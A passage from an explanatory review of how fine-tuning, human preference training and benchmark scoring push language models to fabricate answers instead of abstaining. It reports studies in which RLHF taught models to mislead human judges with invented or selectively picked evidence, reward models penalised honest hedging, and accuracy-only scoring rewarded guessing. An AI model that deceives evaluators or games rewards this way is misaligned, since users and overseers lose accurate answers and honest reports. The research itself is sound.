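During fine-tuning, the model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy. If training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned all the examples, accuracy fell. With half the examples unknown, it dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%.

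Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the dataset made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If the dataset is half known and half unknown examples, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the experiments.

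Much of the loss was in facts the model had known well. Accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes over data made up entirely of unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where one place is could make the model worse at saying who founded another. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers without a basis in its knowledge.

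The model trained on "maybe known" facts was the most accurate overall, scoring 43.6%, against 40.5% for the one trained only on highly known facts. The difference came mainly from questions the base model had answered inconsistently.

Schulman and Goldberg originally predicted that models would fabricate answers about things they do not know, but the main experiment measured how many known facts the model could still produce. Its models answered every question, so it could not show whether they had become less willing to abstain. The experiment establishes that learning new facts in fine-tuning causes errors, but it does not explain why.

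### Habit or interference?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on known facts.

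The researchers doubted that a habit of answering was the cause. To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so a general habit of answering should have done similar damage with either. After the model learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on known facts had dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop never exceeded 4 points, however many places the model learned.

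With 10,000 invented places, the drop was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures, and 10.3 points for realistic names. The drop was larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model's store of facts as a memory in which similar entries overlap. Each subject has a vector k, and each possible answer has a vector u. When the model takes a small training step to learn that a new subject has answer a, its score for answer y to an old subject changes by

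η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products, which measure how closely two vectors align. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so training on one does little damage. The explanation relies on simplifications, and it predicts which names will do more harm but not how much harm they will do.

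This is good evidence that interference, not habit, causes most of the forgetting in these experiments. It is weaker evidence about fabrication on unknown questions, which Kaplan and colleagues did not measure. A model could answer correctly for every real city and still have learned to name a country for any unfamiliar place. The random identifiers may also have been too easy to tell apart from real names, in which case a model could learn to guess for strings starting with "Loc_" without changing how it answers other questions.

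Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found another sign that similarity matters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When all the training examples for one attribute, such as the university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a small number of unknown examples did serious harm if the data contained no known examples of the same attribute. The researchers repeated their key experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

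The errors also spread to other tasks, mostly those with similar wording. When the researchers trained a model on a reasoning task about unknown people, its accuracy dropped by 25.6% on that task, by 17–19% on variants with similar wording, and by about 6% on variants with different wording. Whether a variant matched the original task in meaning made only a small difference.

Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name, which determines the answer, and that the model then relied more on the surrounding words. This fits an earlier finding by Ghosal and colleagues, summarised in *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress subject-specific cues, so that the model gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has the right one.

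If so, some of the lost facts may still be in the model. Dang and colleagues found that ending the training with a small batch of known facts largely restored accuracy on test facts that were not in the batch. That would be hard to explain if the earlier training had erased those facts. In such cases, fine-tuning has narrowed the range of questions the model can answer correctly.

### Ordinary instruction data

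Most of these experiments used short factual questions, but ordinary instruction data contain long answers that mix known facts, unknown facts and advice. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and found a milder version of the same effect. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below the base model's.

*Stick to What You Know* comes closer to testing the original argument because its models could decline to answer. The researchers used OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, and broke each answer into separate claims. They asked the base model Qwen3-4B several questions about each factual claim and counted the claim as known if the model recalled it consistently. They made three versions of the training data that differed in the share of known claims. Each version had 1,777 ordinary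 answers and 302 refusals.

The table shows the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system classified as supported when the resulting models described 500 varied real-world subjects and 500 people. The percentages exclude refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Subjects: supported | Subjects: refusals | People: supported | People: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
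| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

With the same number of refusals in training, the model trained only on known claims declined to describe 214 of the 500 people, while the model trained only on unknown claims declined to describe 4. The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests why. If the ordinary answers contain only known facts, refusals coincide with a lack of knowledge, and the model can learn that connection, which disappears when the ordinary answers are also full of unknown facts.

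Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from refusals, since a model that declines the hardest questions makes fewer errors on the rest. Reducing the share of known claims from all to half changed accuracy a lot, but reducing it from half to none barely changed it. The researchers did not control for the length of the training answers, which became shorter as the known share fell.

### Training on answers the model represents as false

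In all these cases the model lacks the target answer, which is true or at least contradicts nothing the model has learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, by contrast, the model had the right answers and the training data contradicted them. The first experiment trained the model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and measured how often its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to how a well-behaved model should act.

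For mathematics, the misaligned share rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the true options when it had to choose between several. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

A second experiment taught the model false versions of 12 recent events. One set of training data came from instructions to assert the false version, while another described a coherent world in which the false version was true. Models trained on the second set represented the false version as true more strongly, and they were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 events.

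Training a model on facts it does not know makes it fabricate and forget, whereas training it against its beliefs can change its conduct on unrelated subjects. Making a new fact more believable may reduce that change in conduct, but it does not stop the model from guessing about other facts it lacks. The researchers did not test events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it is unclear whether facts that are unknown to the model but do not contradict its beliefs cause any of the broader misconduct.

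The two kinds of data are hard to separate in practice. An annotator's correct answer may contradict something outdated or mistaken that the model learned in pretraining. SliCK would class such a question as unknown, because the model never gives the right answer, even if it gives the same wrong answer all 170 times.

### How much training data is unknown

The effect on a commercial chatbot depends on how many of its training answers contain facts it does not know. There is little public evidence on this because developers seldom publish their training data. The data for the official Qwen 3 chat model, for example, are not available. *Stick to What You Know* counted 79.4% of the factual claims in the OASST1 dataset as known to Qwen3-4B. A larger model would probably know more of them, but companies also pay specialists to write training answers, and those may contain facts that even a large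 model does not know.

Some developers already try to avoid the problem. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team chose fine-tuning examples to fit what the model had learned in pretraining. Commercial training also tends to be much shorter than the 50 passes that did the most damage to PaLM 2-S, although Dang and colleagues found clear harm after only three. None of these experiments used a model nearly as large as today's leading systems, so they do not show how much of those systems' fabrication starts in supervised fine-tuning.

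## How human preferences come to reward confident answers

In preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model makes its own guesses. Whether it keeps guessing depends on how raters judge those guesses and on how training turns their judgements into a reward.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one. Training needs a number for each answer, including answers no rater has seen. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes as the standard assumption. It gives every answer a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

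P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%.

The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs this score instead of token probabilities. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for each pair:

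loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

A reward model's scores are only relative. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so no particular score means "true". If both answers are fabrications, the rater still picks one, and training raises that answer's score just as it would for a correct answer.

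The comparisons also don't record the rater's reasons. A rater may choose a plain answer over a hedged one because it is correct or because it reads better, and the data look the same either way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this ambiguity can mislead the reward model even when raters are careful. If confident answers from the starting model tend to be correct, the reward model learns that sounding confident is good. That rule works on familiar questions but fails beyond the knowledge boundary, where a confident tone may not indicate accuracy.

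Developers typically build a reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model, so it probably lacks many of the same facts. It may be unable to tell whether a stranger's birthday is 3 July or 15 June, but it can easily distinguish either date from "I'm not sure". Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human preferences, similarly argued in a talk that a reward model can easily recognise and penalise visible uncertainty, which encourages confident answers. The talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), offered no measurements, and Almeida's company now sells a model trained by a rival method.

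### Turning the score into behaviour

The next step adjusts the language model to earn higher scores without moving too far from where it started. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the answers π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. β controls how strongly divergence is penalized. With no penalty, the optimal model would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if it scored only slightly higher than the others.

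At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r − β × log(π / π_ref) to be the same for every answer, which gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The new probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by the exponential term, then rescaled to add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds against that answer are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

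This formula can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose a plain answer over an otherwise identical hedged one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plain answer's reward is 0.2 higher. If the starting model hedges half the time, the optimal model hedges 45% of the time when β is 1, the same rate at which raters choose the hedged answer. When β is 0.1, it hedges only 12% of the time. Real training may stop well before the optimum, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of preference models, also concludes that standard pipelines can magnify subtle quirks in the data.

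*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO learns from the same choices, so it does not avoid the raters' biases.

### Illustration 1: a rater who misses errors

Suppose a model has probability p of being right, and a rater catches a wrong answer with probability d. An answer the rater finds no fault with scores 1, a caught error scores −c, and abstaining scores a. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the incentives.

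A right answer earns 1. A wrong one earns 1 if the rater misses the error and −c otherwise. The expected reward for answering is therefore

p + (1 − p) × [(1 − d) − d × c] = 1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + c)

Answering pays when this exceeds a, or equivalently when

p > 1 − (1 − a) / (d × (1 + c))

If the rater catches every error and abstaining earns nothing, the threshold becomes c / (1 + c), the same as the correctness threshold for a test with penalty c. The table uses a = 0.3 and c = 1.

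| Share of errors the rater catches (d) | When answering pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | Always |
| 35% | Whenever p is above zero |
| 50% | When p is above 30% |
| 80% | When p is above 56% |
| 100% | When p is above 65% |

At d = 0.2, even an answer that is certain to be wrong has an expected reward of 0.6, twice the reward for abstaining. This can happen even if the rater neither likes falsehoods nor dislikes honesty. A model trained on these rewards would learn to answer every question because most of its mistakes go unnoticed.

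A larger penalty could make up for poor detection. With a penalty of c = 9, a rater who catches one error in five produces the same 65% threshold as a rater who catches every error with c = 1. But a choice between two answers can't include such a penalty, because it records only which answer the rater preferred.

### How often raters miss errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether preference training changes how many errors people catch. For one task, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. They then trained it further with either a specialised reward model, built from judgements of such arguments, or a general one, built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For a second task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter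 coding model and based the reward on whether its programs passed two simple tests, because they had found that people checked programs in much the same way.

Thirty-five people judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced the output.

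| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted its wrong answers 41.0% of the time before training with the specialised reward model and 65.1% afterwards. With the general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

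In the illustration's terms, d fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first case and from 0.53 to 0.30 in the second. With a = 0.3 and c = 1, answering before training would have earned more expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being correct was above about 41% in the first case or 34% in the second. After training, it would have done so at essentially any chance. The models in the experiment could not abstain, so these thresholds are calculated, not observed. But the experiment shows that d can fall during training, and guessing becomes more rewarding as a model gets better at convincing raters.

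The judges' comments suggested that some answers had become more convincing by citing evidence that was invented or picked selectively from the passage, and others by making consistent arguments with subtle errors in causal reasoning. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The models were small, and the tasks were chosen to be hard to check in the time allowed, so the figures probably overstate how often raters miss simple errors.

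### How raters and reward models treat doubt

In Illustration 1, the rater gives abstaining a fixed reward and notices only errors. If people also dislike answers that express doubt, the model has a stronger incentive to guess.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters were therefore biased against doubt rather than in favor of emphatic certainty. These figures do not control for answer quality, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

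A fabrication in the plain style is still risky because it conveys confidence even without words that express certainty. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening of a chatbot's reply to a difficult question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on it. People relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

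The researchers also tested an open reward model whose training data included these datasets. They gave it questions about capitals, each answered only with an opening such as "I think it's" and no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain one, a far more lopsided preference than the raters showed. The comparison is only suggestive because the incomplete replies were unlike ordinary training examples, but the direction matches the raters' bias.

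Leng and colleagues held the answer fixed and changed only the stated confidence. They took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and appended a confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Both models in the main comparison, one of them trained with DPO, consistently rated the high-confidence version of an answer above the low-confidence version, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers attached high confidence to the rejected answers and low confidence to the chosen ones, the models picked the rejected answer far more often.

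### Tests on newer reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in newer ones. They tested the older model from the study by Zhou and colleagues, here called DeBERTa, alongside four newer models. Each test compared an answer introduced by "The answer is" with the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

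A reward model that handled uncertainty well would rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. The first column of numbers below shows how much less often each model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer was the hedged one, averaged over four sets of questions. The other columns cover MMLU.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly |
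|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 30.9% | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 56.8% | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46.3% | 2.4% |

The average loss was 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B led the public ranking on RewardBench2, a newer version of the test, yet on MMLU it scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. DeBERTa was much worse at recognising good answers in general, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its smaller loss is not evidence that older models treated doubt better.

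The reward model also penalized hedging on questions it got wrong. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B failed to rank the correct answer first, it still scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% on questions it got right. A model trained on these scores would have almost no incentive to reserve hedging for difficult questions.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. Some newer models also linked confidence to accuracy when the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer. The correlation reached 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with almost zero for DeBERTa.

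Much of the penalty for hedging seems to come from a simple response to wording. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward models' internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from later activations. The accuracy lost to hedging fell below 2 points in all four newer models, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model against the corrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much its answers would change.

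### Illustration 2: a reward that follows the model's own guesses

Preference training can also increase confidence without any hedges to penalise. Suppose the starting model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward for each answer equals the logarithm of its starting probability. The optimum becomes

π* ∝ π_ref × exp(log π_ref / β) = π_ref^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.5, this cubes the starting probabilities. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004.

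If the starting model was calibrated, its most probable answer is right 60% of the time on questions like this one. After training, that answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 88.5%. The accuracy of sampled answers rises from 46% to 56% because the model produces its most probable answer more often. The average probability it gives to the answers it produces rises much more, from 46% to 80%.

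The effect needs some initial difference in probability. If the model has no information about a birthday, all 365 dates start equally likely, and cubing their probabilities leaves them equally likely. But if an irrelevant association makes one date twice as likely as another, it becomes eight times as likely as the other after training.

Such a reward is an extreme case, but there is evidence that human preferences lean this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour text that base models assign a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model could copy these preferences perfectly and still favour conventional answers. More data would not remove the bias, because the judgements themselves are biased.

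The starting probabilities also limit how far raters can correct a model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a model that starts out strongly favoring one response can still favor it after RLHF, even when raters prefer another. Suppose a model initially abstains on 1% of attempts at a question, and raters prefer the abstention to its usual answer 90% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal model abstains only 8.3% of the time. With β = 0.5, it abstains 45% of the time, which is still half the rate at which raters prefer abstention. If supervised fine-tuning has reduced the probability of abstaining to zero, no finite reward can raise it.

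Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue more broadly in *Know When You're Wrong* that training on reward can cause this kind of sharpening. Training on likelihood, as in pretraining and SFT, teaches the model to match how often each answer occurs in the data. Training on reward teaches it to favour whatever scores best, so repeated updates can turn a small advantage into near-certainty. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this process but does not restore the goal of matching frequencies.

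Their experiment supports only part of that argument. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks with SFT, DPO, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They measured confidence by the probabilities of answer labels, or by the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
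|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Neither GRPO nor DPO increased the expected calibration error. The researchers attribute the small improvements to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the model's confidence. Supervised fine-tuning corrected most of the miscalibration, which further reward training did not do. DPO also made confidence slightly less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that first round.

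### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

A biased reward model matters only if the language model learns to exploit it. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, a supervised fine-tuned one and one also trained with RLHF. When prompted to state how sure they were, the first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often, which suggests that preference training caused the change. Leng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two pairs of models, whose stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale after preference training.

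Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Language models trained against it were less overconfident than those trained against the original. This is stronger evidence that the reward model causes overconfidence than a comparison of finished models would be, because one control run used the same confidence prompts with the original reward model and produced a worse-calibrated model.

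Lamparth and colleagues got a different result with a newer reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell 27.1 points because of hedging in the earlier test. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against it for 600 steps, the language model's average stated confidence was still about 80%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA was still 56%. So training against a reward model with a strong bias against hedging does not always make a language model more confident.

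One possible reason is that the starting model had already gone through alignment training, which may have removed most of its doubt. The test also required a numerical confidence, while the reward model's bias applied to hedges in ordinary prose. The experiment did not measure how often the model hedged without being asked.

Stated confidence rose when the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward. At the strongest setting, the penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose to 84%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 41%. Scores on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change, so the damage appeared when the model had to produce an answer itself. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score the resulting text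 as more confident. A developer who penalizes length to reduce wordiness could therefore make fabrication worse.

The results also vary between released models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their authors' ages and genders. GPT-4o reported 86% confidence on average but was right 25% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reported 64% and was right 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in some sessions, which GPT-4o never did. DeepSeek V4, another recent model, reported 88% confidence but was right 23% of the time. The study used only three texts and did not examine training, so it cannot explain these differences. It is one example of a newer model avoiding the overconfidence of an older one from the same company.

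### Why InstructGPT fabricated less than GPT-3

The best-known early use of preference training seems to contradict the argument. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 using written demonstrations and then human rankings. They tested both models on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

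A closed-domain task gives the rater the evidence needed to check an answer. If a summary of a short article mentions an event that isn't in the article, the rater can find the mistake by rereading the article. In the first illustration, d is then close to 1, and fabrication lowers the expected reward. A question about an obscure person's birthday comes with nothing to check the answer against, so d depends on what the rater knows or is willing to look up. The same training can therefore discourage fabrication in summaries while encouraging it in answers from memory.

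Raters who have the source can still miss many errors, as the judges did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Those judges had long passages and little time, and the model had learned to argue for its answer. How easily a rater can check a particular claim matters more than whether the task is nominally closed-domain.

The InstructGPT comparison also combines two stages of training, first on demonstrations and then on rankings. GPT-3 was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from the demonstrations rather than the rankings. Inventing details in a summary is a different fault from capability misalignment, and training can teach a model to stick to a supplied text without making it more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

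Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, expected reinforcement learning to teach models when to hedge. The evidence is compatible with this if the reward ranks a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one. A model that can partly tell when it is guessing would then earn more reward by expressing doubt at those times. But Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on MMLU, and all five usually ranked the unhedged wrong answer higher, so training against them would teach models not to express doubt when guessing. Replacing the rater with an automatic check would catch more errors but would not by itself reward abstaining.

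## Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know"

An automatic check can catch every wrong answer and still encourage guessing. The usual check awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Many tests of language models and many forms of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use this scoring. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after alignment training partly because tests are scored this way.

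### Why guessing pays

When errors and abstentions both score 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess is strictly better, whatever the model believes about the answer, provided that the marker accepts at least one of a finite number of possible answers. The chances of acceptance then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has some chance of scoring. If a question has no acceptable answer, a guess and an abstention both score 0.

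If each error loses L points, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the probability p of being right is above the correctness threshold, L / (1 + L). Credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and an error nothing, the threshold is t. A penalty of 3 points and a credit of 0.75 points both set the threshold at 75%.

A blind guess at a birthday has p = 1/365. With no penalty, it earns 0.0027 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. A model that guesses on 10,000 such questions can expect about 27 points, along with some 9,973 false statements. With L = 1, each guess is worth

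1/365 − 364/365 = −363/365 ≈ −0.995

so the same 10,000 guesses would lose about 9,945 points. Even a penalty of 1/364 of a point would make a blind guess no better than abstaining. It takes a larger penalty to deter better-informed guesses. A model with a 40% chance of being right gains from guessing until the penalty reaches two-thirds of a point.

The rule is old. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition, where a rejection means declining to classify an uncertain input. Kalai and colleagues cite his paper for what they call the classic approach of penalising errors. Some human exams also penalise errors, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same threshold for a training reward.

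In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues agree that researchers have already built tests that penalise fabrication. They argue that a few such tests have little effect while the main tests reward guessing.

### How the main tests score abstention

To support that claim, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four prominent leaderboards.

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
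|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | The software patch passes tests | None |
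| WildBench | A language model grades the reply from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may score an honest "I don't know" below a partly invented answer. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that do not help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations.

Several of the other tests use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference, and these judges sometimes accept long wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure fabrication. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

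The review dates from mid-2025 and covers influential leaderboards, not a random sample of tests. HELM, the project behind one of them, also runs a test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but leaves that test off the leaderboard it features first.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and a small version of GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison shows how much accuracy alone can leave out. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's post, and the 2026 figures come from a new run for the *Nature* article.

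| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2026 | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy both times, although it gives about three times as many wrong answers. A small penalty for errors would reverse the ranking. In the 2026 run, the two models would tie at a penalty of 0.08 points per error, and at a penalty of 1 point GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. Both scores are below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining every time, because even GPT-5-mini was wrong on 57% of the questions it answered.

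The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of guessing. Another run comes closer to isolating it. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything when the prompt said that only right answers earn credit and that it should guess if unsure. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right. Under accuracy scoring, those guesses raised the model's score by almost 6 points, with no penalty for the added errors.

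### How scores reach the model

In RLVR, the benchmark score is itself the reward, so it directly changes the model's parameters. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models, training data and methods, so a score can shape the finished product even if no training run uses it.

GRPO gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average for the group of answers to the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that out of ten attempts, one is right and earns a reward of 1, while four wrong answers and five abstentions earn 0. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right answer has an advantage of 3 and each of the others −0.33. The five guesses have a total advantage of +1.67 and the five abstentions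 −1.67. Training therefore shifts the model towards guessing, even though four of the five guesses were wrong.

If all ten attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the model does not change. A question far beyond the model's knowledge therefore creates no direct pressure to guess. The model can still learn to guess on such questions if the habit spreads from questions where guessing sometimes succeeds.

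Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple remedy for hallucination would look to a developer comparing scores to select a model. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table compares results without and with the remedy. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and the published score with a 1-point penalty.

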